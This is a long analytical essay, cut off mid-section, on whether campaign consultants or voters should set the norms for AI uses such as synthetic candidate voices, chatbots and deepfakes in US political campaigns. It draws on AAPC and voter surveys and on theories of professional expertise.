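# Whose judgments should set acceptable AI uses when practitioners and publics disagree

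## The disagreement and the people who write the rules

People who use AI in their work often accept uses that the people affected by them reject. Whoever writes the rules for those uses has to decide how much each side's judgment should count. Political campaigns in the United States are a clear example of this problem.

In April 2026 Clark Dean, an Atlanta businessman running in the Republican primary for governor of Georgia, launched a chatbot called Dean Machine. It answers voters' questions about his positions at any hour, and his staff review what people ask. The Clark Dean campaign promised clear notices that the bot is an AI tool and not the candidate in *Georgia Gubernatorial Candidate Clark Dean Launches “Dean Machine”* (2026). "We're not trying to trick anyone," Dean said. But the bot speaks as Dean. After someone told it to be honest about his low poll numbers, it replied in part,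 "If I lose having made that case honestly, I can live with that," according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Voters back AI rules as campaigns’ fake videos, deepfakes prompt concerns* (2026).

Dean Machine is a chatbot, but other campaigns have used AI voices. The 51st's *How D.C.'s political campaigns are (and aren't) using AI* described a campaign phone line on which AI answered callers in the voice of Vincent Orange, a candidate for mayor of Washington, D.C. Vendors also train bots to text like a candidate. Javaid (2026) reported in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that these bots converse with thousands of potential voters at once.

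Political consultants are split on whether a campaign may use AI to speak in a candidate's voice if it discloses the use, and most voters object even with disclosure. In the American Association of Political Consultants' *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026), 48 percent of consultants called a disclosed use of this kind ethical and 40 percent called it unethical. In a poll that Greenwood (2026) reported in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, 80 percent of likely voters called a similar use unacceptable. Both questions were about synthetic audio, so neither measured opinion of a chatbot like Dean's.

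### Practitioners, affected publics and AI experts

Here, a practitioner is a professional who uses AI in work that affects other people, such as a campaign consultant, physician or journalist. The affected public is those other people, such as voters, patients or readers. An AI expert is someone who researches or builds AI.

Practitioners and AI experts know different things, so it would be a mistake to treat them as one group. Consultants know deadlines, clients and what an ad has to do. Most of them use AI as ordinary users do. Three quarters of those in the AAPC survey use it for standalone tasks, such as asking a chatbot a question, and 18 percent were not familiar with agentic AI, meaning tools that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. An AI expert may understand how a model clones a voice but have no experience of a campaign and no income that depends on one. So a poll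 that finds AI experts more relaxed than the general public is no evidence about consultants. Keeping the groups separate also allows a useful comparison. Consultants differ from voters both in what they know and in what they earn from AI, and a group with technical knowledge but no campaign income might help to separate the effects of knowledge and income.

The affected public includes people who use AI. In the poll Greenwood reported, 61 percent of likely voters said they use AI tools a few times a month, and about a quarter said they use them daily. Voters belong to the affected public because the ads reach them, whether or not they use AI.

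People within an affected public also differ in how much they stand to gain or lose from a decision. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) made a video in which an AI version of Senator Chuck Schumer speaks a quote he had given to a news outlet. Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the ‘Deep-Not-So-Fake’* noted that he had not given permission. Schumer has more at stake in that video than a voter who scrolls past it. Former Representative Bobby Rush, by contrast, asked the producers of an endorsement ad to restore his voice with AI after throat cancer had weakened it, and he told viewers so in the ad, according to The Daily Signal's *Artificial intelligence is taking over political campaigns* (2026). A single question about "AI voices" could cover both cases.

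These groups are roles, and one person can hold several, so a survey that puts someone in a single group records only one of their roles. A consultant who makes ads with AI is also a patient when her doctor uses it to read a scan, and a voter in races she isn't working on. Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" and drafted a proposal to block new data centers that lack constituents' consent. His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters, which he told CBS News was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026).

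### Four kinds of rule

A usage norm is any rule or shared standard for which uses of AI are acceptable. The four main kinds of written norm are statutes, professional codes, usage policies and model specifications. They differ in who writes them, how breaches are punished, and when the public can comment.

Legislators write statutes, but outsiders can testify at hearings, lobby, and later vote against those legislators. By the spring of 2026, at least 30 states had passed laws that ban generative AI in campaign communications or require disclosure of its use, usually through a label, according to The 51st. New York's law requires an easily readable notice on the image, video or audio itself, stating that it "has been manipulated". The law exempts satire and parody, and 404 Media reported that Bruce Blakeman, a candidate for governor, defended his AI video on roughly those grounds.

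State officials and courts enforce these laws, typically after the ad has run. In July 2026 Oregon's secretary of state was investigating whether an AI-generated campaign video broke the state's disclosure law (VanderHart, 2026, *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law*). Goldin (2026) found in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that undisclosed ads have kept appearing despite such laws. Courts can also strike down a law, as happened in California in August 2025 (WBUR, 2026).

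Legislators run campaigns themselves, so when they write campaign laws they are regulating their own conduct, which is mostly not true of medical laws. In 2025, D.C. Council member Charles Allen introduced a bill to require disclaimers on AI political ads and ban such ads in the last 90 days before an election. The same day, his colleague Trayon White posted a video of a realistic AI avatar urging voters to support White. The bill has not moved forward. In Georgia, State Representative Todd Jones opened a 2024 committee hearing with an AI video that falsely showed two activists endorsing a bill they opposed. The bill targeted that kind of deception. Georgia's legislators still ended their 2026 session without a broad framework for AI in campaigns, citing free speech, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The free-speech concern is serious because the First Amendment generally protects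 political speech. But legislators hire campaign consultants, so they are hardly neutral between consultants and voters on this subject.

The public can also weigh in when an agency applies a statute. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided in 2024 that political calls to cellphones need the recipient's consent if they use an AI voice. In August 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth petitioned for a waiver of that requirement. The commission took comments until October 5 and replies until October 19, and several advocacy groups filed against the petition. An FCC spokesperson said there were "zero plans" to act on the petition, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026).

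A profession's own association writes its code, usually through its board or ethics committee. Outsiders can contribute to the draft if the association invites them. Later they can file a complaint about a member, and the association can reprimand or expel that member. A political consultant expelled by the AAPC can keep taking clients, because consultants don't need a license. Physicians do need one, and licensing boards can revoke it.

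The standards practitioners apply can also drift from their written ones. One consultant in the AAPC survey had judged the Pollies, the association's own awards, and was alarmed to find entries that used AI to fabricate video of opposing candidates, which suggests the entrants thought their peers might reward the practice.

An AI company's usage policy sets binding terms for what customers may do with its models. Company staff write the policy, generally without having to consult anyone first, and they can enforce it quickly by cutting off access, without going to court. In 2024 Victor Miller told voters in Cheyenne, Wyoming, that if elected mayor he would govern through VIC, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and OpenAI moved to shut VIC down, as Thier (2024) recounted in *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate*. Voters who dislike a campaign's bot can report it to the company,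 but they have no vote on the policy.

A model specification is a company's written account of how its models should behave, and it guides their training. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Unlike usage policies, which bind customers, a specification is enforced mostly before any customer uses the model, when the company trains the model to behave as described and tests the result. If the training works, the model refuses when a campaign asks for a forbidden deepfake (realistic synthetic audio, image or video of a real person). Outsiders can criticize a specification once the company publishes it, or earlier if the company asks for comments.

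Statutes give the public its most secure say over the rules, but they are slow to pass. Dean Machine went live in Georgia, which had no broad statute on campaign AI. If it runs on a commercial company's model, that company's terms and training probably limited it more than Georgia's election law did.

### Four questions about one use

People who write and report on surveys often conflate four questions: whether a use is acceptable, whether campaigns should have to disclose it, whether it should be illegal, and who should decide. A person's answer to one does not determine their answers to the others.

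People can find a use of AI unacceptable without wanting it to be illegal. In Greenwood's account, 46 percent of likely voters found it unacceptable for a campaign to write fundraising messages with AI, even when the campaign discloses it. Many of them may think this is shabby but not want anyone fined for it. A question about acceptability can also be mistaken for one about legality. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution asked Georgia's leading Senate campaigns to pledge not to put words in opponents' mouths with deepfakes. Representative Mike Collins's campaign, which had already done this to Senator Jon Ossoff, replied that it would "continue to use all methods permissible under the law", although the newspaper had not asked about legality.

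Views on disclosure are harder to interpret. One Republican consultant in the AAPC survey opposed restrictions on the technology but wanted mandatory disclosure whenever AI produces another person's likeness. A voter could just as consistently support mandatory labels and think a labeled clip is wrong. For some people, a disclosure rule amounts to a ban. Megan Sullivan, a Democratic media consultant, told a panel covered by Campaigns & Elections that the makers of the Schumer video would not have made it if they had been forced to label it. The video had the words "AI GENERATED" in a corner, but she thought that was not enough. Survey respondents who read the word "disclosed" may therefore imagine anything from a spoken announcement to small print, and may be judging different ads.

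In the AAPC survey, 67 percent of consultants wanted more government regulation of AI in campaigns. But 49 percent wanted the industry (associations, consultants or technology companies) to take the lead in setting standards, while 44 percent chose government. Because 67 and 49 add up to more than 100, at least 16 percent of the consultants wanted both more government regulation and industry leadership on standards.

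The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's poll illustrates the blurring. Two thirds of Georgia Republicans and nearly four in five Democrats said the government should do more to regulate AI. In a story about campaign deepfakes, the newspaper presented this as support for restrictions, but the finding as reported concerns AI in general. Respondents worried about jobs or children's chatbots would also have said yes.

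### From a gap to a rule

A good survey can show how many people in a group accept a use and how far one group differs from another. The gap between consultants and voters is a descriptive finding of this kind, but even these findings have limits. The AAPC interviewed 213 of its members, with a margin of error of 6.7 points, so the eight-point lead for "ethical" on the disclosed voice could be chance.

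A survey cannot by itself show whose judgment should set the rules. Suppose four in five voters think a disclosed AI voice is unacceptable. Concluding that campaigns must not use one requires a further premise, perhaps that the people a message targets should decide how campaigns may address them. Someone who thinks experienced practitioners should set the standards of their craft can accept the same figures and conclude that consultants should settle the matter among themselves. This disagreement is about who should decide, so a larger sample would not resolve it. Asking the public who should decide would not resolve it either, because the result would be more opinions, and someone would still have to decide whose opinion on that question should count.

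One can also read the voter figures as carrying no moral weight. Julie Sweet, the AAPC's director of advocacy and industry relations, told Greenwood that the goal for campaigns is still "to get to 50 percent plus one", and that the question is whether the technology helps. A consultant who thinks this way would weigh voters' disapproval against the benefit of cheaper ads, and would no longer count it as an objection if the ads won anyway.

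Surveys do have some bearing on the normative question, though. If a synthetic voice is wrong partly because listeners feel tricked by it, then listeners are best placed to say whether they do. Their judgment is evidence about a harm, but it doesn't settle how much that harm should count against whatever the campaign gains.

### Three answers

One answer is that practitioners should set the norms, mainly through self-regulation, where a profession or industry writes and enforces rules for its own members. Defenders of this view argue that practitioners know what the work requires and can tell harmful uses from those that only sound bad when described in a poll.

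A rival answer is that the affected publics should decide. Its defenders appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. They add that practitioners benefit from uses whose harms fall on other people, which is a reason to give practitioners' approval less weight.

The remaining answer is to divide the decision between the two groups. Consultants might choose their own tools for research and drafting, while voters set the rules for synthetic voices that address them. Anyone who defends this answer has to explain which uses each group should decide, and who makes that assignment.

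## What campaign consultants and voters each accept

The choice among the three answers matters only for uses on which consultants and voters disagree, since all three produce the same rules where the groups agree. Two surveys from 2026 give a fair idea of which uses those are. The AAPC surveyed its members in March, and its foundation commissioned a survey of likely voters that was published in October. A consultants' association has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much voters dislike consultants' tools, so slanted questions seem less of a worry than in a poll from a group that campaigns against AI.

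The AAPC invited members by email and text to an online questionnaire between March 7 and 15. The 213 who completed it are mostly senior. Fifty-seven percent own their firm or are partners in it, and three quarters have at least ten years of experience. Democrats and Republicans each made up 45 percent of respondents. The survey's margin of error assumes that respondents are like a random sample of members, so it doesn't account for the possibility that members with strong views on AI were more likely to reply.

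The voter survey was much larger, with 1,568 respondents and a margin of error of about 2.5 points on the same assumption. Greenwood paraphrased its questions and gave only the share of voters who called each use unacceptable. Consultants had more options, ranging from "very ethical" to "very unethical", and could also answer that it depends on the context.

### Where the questions match

Two uses of AI appear in both surveys, in similar but not identical words. The questions about synthetic audio of a candidate match well, while those about fundraising messages match more loosely. The other two uses in the table each appear in only one survey.

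| Use of AI | Consultants who call it unethical | Voters who call it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic audio of a candidate | 76% undisclosed, 40% disclosed | 84% undisclosed, 80% disclosed |
| Fundraising messages | Under 20% (2025 survey, disclosure not mentioned) | 51% undisclosed, 46% disclosed |
| Invented testimonials from "typical supporters" | 91% undisclosed, 69% disclosed | No counterpart reported |
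| Video of an opponent saying something invented | No counterpart | 95% undisclosed, 93% disclosed |

The consultants' figure on fundraising comes from an AAPC survey of 200 current and lapsed members in April and May 2025. Of those surveyed, 69 percent called it ethical to have AI draft fundraising emails that mimic a candidate's tone and personal voice. The association dropped the question in 2026. Voters objected more than twice as often as consultants, even though the consultants were asked about mimicry, which sounds more suspect than the plain message-writing in Greenwood's paraphrase. However, "draft" suggests that a person finishes the email, and the two surveys were almost a year and a half apart. The gap is probably real, but its size is unknown.

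The closest measure of public opinion on invented testimonials comes from commercial advertising. Gallup found that 62 percent of American adults consider it unacceptable for businesses to create people or voices in ads with AI, even with clear disclosure. That is close to the 69 percent of consultants who call disclosed fake supporters unethical. A fake supporter is worse than an invented person in a commercial ad, because it is also false evidence that people support the candidate. Even so, these surveys give no evidence that consultants are unusually tolerant of inventing people.

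The AAPC did not ask its members in either year about a video that puts invented words in an opponent's mouth. Its nearest question, in 2025, was about edits that change the context of a photo or video, such as removing protest signs or adding a crowd. Ninety percent called such edits unethical without disclosure, and 63 percent called them unethical even with it. The association's official position on deceptive deepfakes is stricter. The AAPC (2023) told members that a disclaimer does not make one acceptable, and 93 percent of voters take roughly the same view of the opponent video. It is unknown how many consultants agree with their association about this use, which voters reject more than any other.

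### What disclosure is worth to each group

Disclosure cuts the share of consultants who call synthetic candidate audio unethical from 76 to 40 percent. Among voters, the share who call it unacceptable falls only from 84 to 80 percent, so the gap between the two groups grows from 8 points to 40. The two groups disagree mostly about whether a label makes the audio acceptable.

Chance cannot explain the 32-point difference between the consultants' 36-point drop and the voters' 4-point drop. In the worst case for this comparison, each respondent rated only one version, so each percentage rests on half the sample. The margin of error would then be about 12 points for the consultants' drop, 4 for the voters' drop, and 13 for the difference between them. The difference would still be at least 19 points, though the effect on voters could be close to zero.

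The difference in wording is a more serious problem. In the AAPC question, the candidate reads aloud "a quote that they originally said in a printed article". Once that ad is labeled, nothing in it is false, because the candidate did say the words and listeners know the voice isn't real. The voters' question, as Greenwood describes it, concerned a voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate. Some voters probably imagined the voice saying things the candidate had never said, and a label on the voice would not fix that. Two groups with the same principles could therefore have given different answers.

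The AAPC's other questions allow a rough check on how much of the drop is due to the real quote, because some of them describe content that is not real. Disclosure lowered the share of consultants who called invented testimonials unethical by 22 points in 2026 and by 23 in 2025. For edits that change the context, the drop in 2025 was 27 points. For the audio question, it was 38 points that year, from 84 to 46 percent. This suggests that the real quote accounts for roughly 11 to 15 points of the audio drop, or about a third. The estimate is crude, since a fake supporter differs from a synthetic quote in other ways too. But the remaining drop of more than 20 points is still far larger than any change among voters, the biggest of which was 5 points, on fundraising messages.

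The "depends" option matters less for the effect of disclosure than for views of undisclosed audio. Ten percent of consultants answered "depends" or "don't know" about undisclosed audio, and 12 percent did so about disclosed audio. If they had been forced to choose, the effect of disclosure would be smallest if all of the first group called undisclosed audio ethical and all of the second called disclosed audio unethical. Even then, disclosure would raise the share calling the audio ethical by 24 points. Hardly anyone would answer that way, since it would mean judging the audio more strictly because it was labeled.

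It is more natural to assume that the undecided consultants would have leaned toward "unethical" both times. In that case, 86 percent of consultants would reject undisclosed audio, compared with 84 percent of voters, so the 8-point gap may not exist. The gap on disclosed audio would shrink from 40 points to 28, which is still large.

Another difference in wording works in the opposite direction, because it gave voters the milder case in one respect. The AAPC did not specify whose candidate was speaking, so a consultant could have pictured an attack ad like the NRSC's Schumer video, whose target had not consented. Voters judged a campaign's use of its own candidate's voice, presumably with consent, yet they still objected more than consultants did.

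The remaining difference is between the words "unethical" and "unacceptable". A voter can find a synthetic voice unacceptable because it is off-putting, without thinking that anyone has behaved unethically. Labeling the voice wouldn't change that reaction, so the word "unacceptable" could both raise the voters' figures and limit how much a label lowers them. The size of this effect can't be estimated from the AAPC's data. The real quote could account for perhaps 14 of the 32 points between the two groups, and "unacceptable" for some more. Wording seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, but confirming that would require asking both groups identical questions.

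However, in Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), 74 percent of 1,000 respondents said that campaigns should always have to disclose when they write, edit or generate messages with AI. Many consultants treat a label as an excuse for using AI, but this result and the 4-point drop together suggest that most voters think campaigns owe them a label and that the label does not excuse the use.

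Campaigns do not reliably provide the label, either. The newsletter Anchor Change surveyed 68 campaign professionals in May 2026. Of those who used AI for content that voters see, 12 percent always disclosed it, and 31 percent did not disclose it or had not decided. In a companion poll of 1,010 likely voters, 78 percent called disclosure of AI-generated content important. The survey of professionals is weak evidence because its sample was small and self-selected, and much of the unlabeled content may have been email that AI had tidied up. But if the figures are roughly right, many consultants approve of some AI uses on the condition that they are disclosed, and campaigns often don't disclose them.

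### Ordinary uses of AI

Most uses of AI in campaigns are more routine than synthetic voices. The AAPC asked consultants about two routine uses, making minimal edits to an ad (such as adding an American flag in the background) and testing and optimizing digital ads with machine learning trained on past campaign data. Large majorities called both ethical. The exact figures should be quoted with care because the 2026 slide deck appears to have the two totals reversed.

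On the slide with the totals, 87 percent of respondents called minimal edits ethical and 80 percent said the same of ad testing. A later slide splits the same answers by how often people use AI, with 84 percent of daily users and 74 percent of everyone else calling minimal edits ethical. Those two groups make up the whole sample, so the total for minimal edits cannot be above 84 percent. Weighting the groups by size gives 80 percent for minimal edits and 87 percent for ad testing, the reverse of the totals slide.

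The same slide also swaps the comparison figures for 2025. It shows 85 percent for minimal edits and 77 percent for ad testing, the reverse of the association's original 2025 report. The AAPC Foundation's *AAPC Member Views on Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a written summary of the 2025 survey, matches the original report. So the correct figure for ad testing in 2026 is almost certainly 87 percent.

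Greenwood's article has no voter figure for ad testing, but an academic survey comes close to providing one. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026) surveyed 1,199 Americans in April 2024 through the polling company Ipsos, with quotas for age, gender, region and education. They wrote short descriptions of fifteen campaign tasks and sorted them into campaign operations, voter outreach and deception. Each respondent saw three randomly chosen tasks from each category and rated their agreement with the statement "This AI use is not how political campaigns should act" on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted any answer above the midpoint as a perceived norm violation.

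| Task for which the campaign uses AI | Category | See a norm violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fake social media posts from supposed supporters | Deception | 70% |
| Deepfakes that flatter the campaign's candidate | Deception | 69% |
| Deepfakes that attack an opponent | Deception | 68% |
| Messages to journalists from supposed supporters | Deception | 64% |
| Robocalls that pose as the candidate or a volunteer | Deception | 64% |
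| Lifelike digital characters that talk with people | Operations | 64% |
| Emails and call scripts tailored to the recipient | Outreach | 59% |
| Digital ads tailored to the individual ("ad optimization") | Outreach | 58% |
| Funny or creative pictures of the candidate | Operations | 57% |
| Predicting which voters are worth contacting | Outreach | 56% |
| Writing emails, speeches and policy documents | Operations | 55% |
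| Finding likely donors and improving appeals to them | Outreach | 55% |
| Testing messages on simulated focus groups | Outreach | 55% |
| Transcribing meetings, speeches and broadcasts | Operations | 53% |
| Planning which homes volunteers visit | Operations | 48% |

Consultants and the public answered questions about different practices. The AAPC asked consultants about finding out which messages work best, without mentioning individuals, and 87 percent approved. In the public survey, 58 percent thought campaigns should not use AI for ad optimization. The full description of that practice, in the appendix to the preprint that Jungherr and colleagues posted in 2024, is about ads that vary with a person's "interests, concerns, or characteristics".

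A question that the AAPC asked only in 2025 is a better match. It described campaigns that use data to infer who has lost a job, cares for a relative or is short of money, and then tailor emotional appeals to them. Sixty-nine percent of consultants called that ethical, even though it is a more pointed description of tailoring than the one the public rated. The gap on tailored ads therefore looks real, even if 87 against 58 is the wrong way to express it.

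More than half of the respondents also said that having AI transcribe meetings and speeches is not how campaigns should act, only 4 points below the 58 percent who said this about ad optimization. With fewer than 500 ratings per task, that difference could easily be chance. So many people probably don't have a considered objection to transcripts. Some may dislike any AI in politics, and people also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. The 58 percent mostly reflects a general unease about AI in campaigns, with perhaps a little extra for tailored ads.

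The ranking of the tasks is more informative than the percentages themselves. The five deceptive tasks average 67 percent, outreach 57 and operations 55. Once the researchers controlled for respondents' characteristics, ratings of outreach and operations overlapped, while deception remained distinct. The task descriptions probably contributed to this difference, since those of deceptive tasks include words such as "fake" and "pretending", while the one for transcription mentions that it saves valuable time. Given this wording, a gap of 10 or 12 points is smaller than one might expect. The agree-or-disagree format may have narrowed it, because voters in the 2026 survey distinguished more sharply between uses. Their opposition ranged from 46 percent for disclosed fundraising messages to 95 percent for an undisclosed fake video of an opponent.

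Jungherr and colleagues classed lifelike digital characters as campaign operations, which is an odd fit because the characters answer questions and start conversations with website visitors, much as Clark Dean's chatbot does. The public judged them as harshly as robocalls that pose as the candidate. The description mentions no pretense, only that the characters "look and sound very real". People may have assumed that a realistic character would fool someone, or they may object to a machine talking to them on a campaign's behalf whether or not it fools anyone. If the second explanation is right, a rule against deception would leave many of them unsatisfied.

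These ratings date from April 2024, before most voters had seen much AI in campaign ads, and they may have shifted since. But the dislike has not gone away. In a May 2026 Verasight poll, 45 percent of respondents said they would be less likely to support a candidate whose campaign used AI for materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts.

### Divisions among consultants

Consultants disagree about these uses, and their views differ more by how often they use AI than by party. The AAPC's breakdown of the 2026 answers gives the share of each group that calls each use unethical.

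| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Daily AI users | Other consultants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's printed quote as audio, undisclosed | 81% | 68% | 70% | 84% |
| Candidate's printed quote as audio, disclosed | 45% | 36% | 31% | 51% |
| Invented testimonials, undisclosed | 94% | 86% | 88% | 93% |
| Invented testimonials, disclosed | 75% | 63% | 59% | 83% |

Democratic and Republican consultants are 9 points apart on disclosed audio. With fewer than a hundred consultants from each party, that difference could be due to chance. Consultants who use AI daily and those who don't are 20 points apart, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Republican consultants are also more likely than Democratic ones to use AI daily, at 64 percent compared with 49 percent. If daily use were the only thing that mattered, this would put the parties 3 points apart.

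Party may matter more for ads that AI makes from start to finish. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reported that 68 percent of Republican consultants, 56 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of nonpartisans called such ads ethical with disclosure. Without disclosure, the figures were 20, 11 and 6 percent. The article dates these results to 2026, but they average out to the totals in the AAPC's 2025 report, so they almost certainly come from that survey. That year, 58 percent of all consultants called a disclosed ad made entirely by AI ethical, while 42 percent said the same of a disclosed synthetic recording of a real quote. Imitation of a real person seems to bother them more than the amount of work the AI does.

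Disclosure reduces consultants' rejection of synthetic audio by 36 points among Democrats, 32 among Republicans, 39 among daily AI users and 33 among everyone else. The contrast with voters does not depend on AI enthusiasts, since even the consultants who use AI least are 29 points less likely than voters to reject the disclosed version.

Invented testimonials are an exception. Disclosure lowers disapproval from 88 to 59 percent among consultants who use AI daily, but only from 93 to 83 percent among other consultants. The less frequent users are closer to voters, whose judgment of a fake video of an opponent changes very little when the video is labeled. Anyone who wants to defer to the profession on invented testimonials would therefore need to specify which consultants they mean.

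The share of consultants who use AI daily rose from 34 to 57 percent between the two surveys, while the share who call disclosed audio unethical fell from 46 to 40 percent. If new daily users came to think like existing ones, we would expect a fall of about 5 points. The AAPC concluded that growing adoption had not changed members' views on what is ethical, which is also consistent with the margins of error. Disapproval of undisclosed audio fell more, from 84 to 76 percent, which is at the edge of what chance could produce. The samples also differ slightly, since only the 2025 survey included lapsed members. A third survey would help show whether these declines are a trend or noise.

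### What the two groups share

Consultants and voters agree most about undisclosed deception. Among consultants, 91 percent reject undisclosed fake testimonials and 76 percent reject undisclosed synthetic audio, even when the words are real. Among voters, 95 percent reject an undisclosed fake video of an opponent and 84 percent reject an undisclosed synthetic voice. Both groups also worry about misleading content. Sixty-three percent of consultants put deepfakes that mislead voters among their top three concerns about AI in campaigns, and in the voter poll that Anchor Change published, 62 percent named false or misleading content as their top concern about AI in politics. If practitioners set the norms for these uses, they would probably write much the same rule as voters would.

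Both groups are also more comfortable with AI in behind-the-scenes work. When the AAPC asked members in 2026 how AI had helped them most, 38 percent mentioned drafting proposals and other internal material, 37 percent summarizing research, news or transcripts, and only 16 percent creative content such as videos and graphics. In 2024, the public rated planning volunteers' routes and transcription least harshly. In business advertising, Gallup found that 75 percent of adults accept disclosed AI help with brainstorming and early drafts, while 53 percent accept AI-made final text, images or video.

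Julie Sweet of the AAPC drew the same conclusion from the foundation's voter survey, telling Greenwood that voters seem to accept AI for "back-office stuff" and worry more as it becomes a means of deception. Her examples of back-office work included drafting emails and brainstorming fundraising appeals. But voters receive fundraising emails, and about half of those surveyed found it unacceptable for a campaign to write one with AI.

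## The case for letting practitioners set the norms

Campaigns could go on writing fundraising emails with AI if consultants set the rule, but might have to stop if voters did. People who would side with the consultants argue mainly that practitioners know what a tool does in use, can tell a new harm from an old practice done with a new tool, and can write rules specific enough to follow, and that a profession has its own reasons to protect its standing.

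The sociologist Eliot Freidson described the arrangement that supporters of practitioner control have in mind. In *Theory and the Professions*, Freidson (1989) defined a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work itself. He contrasted this with control by consumers, who hire whomever they like, and control by officials or managers, who give orders. He later developed the idea at book length in *Professionalism*. Freidson mostly explained how professions win and keep this control, so anyone who thinks they deserve it has to argue for that separately.

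### Knowing what a tool does in use

Whether a use of AI does harm depends partly on how the tool behaves in real work, which people learn mainly by doing that work. Rules written without this knowledge will ban harmless uses and allow harmful ones, so, the argument goes, practitioners should write the rules.

The premises are plausible for campaigns. In the AAPC survey, 66 percent of consultants reported problems with the accuracy or reliability of AI output, and 52 percent reported problems with data privacy or security. A voter who sees only the finished ad would rarely learn of these problems.

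Collins and Evans (2002) carefully defended this kind of knowledge in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*. Their main example is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England, after Chernobyl fallout contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep lived and how rainwater behaved on the land, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans credited the farmers with "contributory expertise", meaning enough knowledge to contribute to a field, which is more than the "interactional expertise" needed to discuss it intelligently with specialists. They thought the farmers belonged in the group that worked out the technical answer, even without certificates. On this view, it doesn't matter that consultants have no license. Computer scientists also have no special authority over campaign work, because Collins and Evans gave scientists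 none outside their own specialties.

They also described cases in which a wider audience made the judgment worse. In 1984 Britain's electricity board publicly crashed a train into a flask built to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented this as proof of safety. Other specialists pointed out that the board had removed the wagon's wheels and the rails beyond the point of impact, and that leaving either in place could have made the crash worse. Later that year two American agencies crashed an airliner to test a fuel meant to reduce fires. The plane burned and newspapers called the fuel a failure, although specialists thought some passengers could have escaped such a fire.

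People who watch a viral deepfake learn that such videos are possible, but not how often they fool anyone. A consultant who tests ads for a living may have a better idea.

However, these are all questions of fact, which Collins and Evans separated from questions about who has a right to decide. They imagined London financiers buying the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and keeping the farmers on as managers. The owners' rights would have passed to the financiers, while the expertise would have stayed with the farmers. They also said that specialists alone should not decide what to do about genetically modified food while the science is unsettled, partly because specialists' view of "what is acceptable in terms of ethics, or risk" may differ from the public's.

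Consultants' knowledge therefore gives them a right to be heard on how a chatbot fails or what a cloned voice can do. They should be heard more than once, since the tools keep changing and Collins and Evans thought experts have to respond to such changes in person. But their knowledge doesn't give them a right to decide whether voters must put up with the voice. This conclusion doesn't depend on the broader objection that knowing more gives nobody authority over other people.

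Consultants' knowledge is also incomplete, because other people see and hear the ads. Collins and Evans suggested that experienced viewers may judge art better than artists do, since artists make it for people to experience. They meant critics, so their point doesn't show that voters in general should judge the ads, but it does weaken the claim that making an ad qualifies someone to judge it.

### Old practices and new tools

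One Republican consultant in the AAPC survey, who uses AI several times a day, complained that deepfake laws in 26 states are "way too broad". The consultant wrote that these laws regulate approaches the industry has used for decades "simply because they involve AI", and that "AI dramatizations are ethically no different than actors." Another Republican called AI a powerful new tool and said existing laws already apply to it. These are individual comments, and most consultants in the survey wanted more regulation.

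The remark about actors rests on a respectable argument that similar cases should be treated alike. Political ads have long used actors and staged scenes, so if AI changes only how a campaign makes an ad, the AI version is as acceptable as the old one. Practitioners know the old practices best, so they are best placed to notice when AI changes more than how the ad is made.

This argument can expose faults in a law. A statute that required a label on every image altered with AI would cover an American flag added to the background of an ad with AI, but not the same flag pasted in by hand. A legislator who has never made an ad could easily miss this.

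It is hard to decide which cases are alike. Viewers can usually tell that an actor reading a senator's quote is not the senator, but they may not be able to tell with a cloned voice. Actors can also refuse a script, and no campaign could afford enough of them to hold thousands of conversations with voters at once. Consultants can say what campaigns used to do with actors, but finding out whether a cloned voice fools people requires asking listeners or running an experiment.

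Most consultants reject invented AI supporters even with disclosure, but they might also object to hired actors who pose as typical supporters. The AAPC did not ask about such actors, so its findings don't refute the comparison between the two. If members do object to the actors, both practices would be equally wrong.

Someone who sees no difference between AI-generated supporters and hired ones could also conclude that the hired ones always needed a label. A practice's long history shows that practitioners accepted it, but their audiences may never have had a say.

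Consultants can fairly demand that legislators hear such comparisons and explain what they think AI changes. But this is only a right to be consulted, and it doesn't entitle consultants to decide that AI changes nothing.

### Rules specific enough to follow

A rule can guide people only if they can tell beforehand whether an action would break it. Practitioners know which borderline cases come up, so they should be able to write rules that others can follow. Polls are a poor substitute, because an editor who knows that most voters dislike synthetic candidate voices still can't tell whether a campaign may dub a candidate's speech into Spanish in the candidate's own voice.

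Some consultants in the AAPC survey did try to distinguish between uses of AI. One Democrat was mostly concerned about AI in creative work and less about business operations. A Republican wanted rules for "true deepfakes designed to fool" but none for "clear parody". These distinctions are sensible, but an editor would need more guidance than they provide. The Schumer video, for example, combined real words, a fake voice and a small label, and people could disagree about whether its makers designed it to fool anyone.

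The AAPC's question about AI audio of a candidate's printed quote is much more exact, and a rule in those terms would be easy to follow. But consultants are split on whether using such audio is ethical when it is disclosed, so their skill at describing the case doesn't determine what the rule should be.

A clear rule can also be bad. For example, a code might allow any cloned voice as long as a label stays on screen for one second. Legislators can avoid this by setting the aim themselves and asking practitioners to draft the details. Drafting gives practitioners real power, since the size of a label can determine whether anyone reads it, but legislators can send the draft back.

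Most consultants would not be ready to draft the rules. Only 15 percent of those surveyed said they were very familiar with state laws or proposals on AI disclosure, while 30 percent were not very familiar or not familiar at all. Three percent said they do legal or compliance work. If consultants were given the job, a few specialists at the association would probably write the rules.

### A standing to protect

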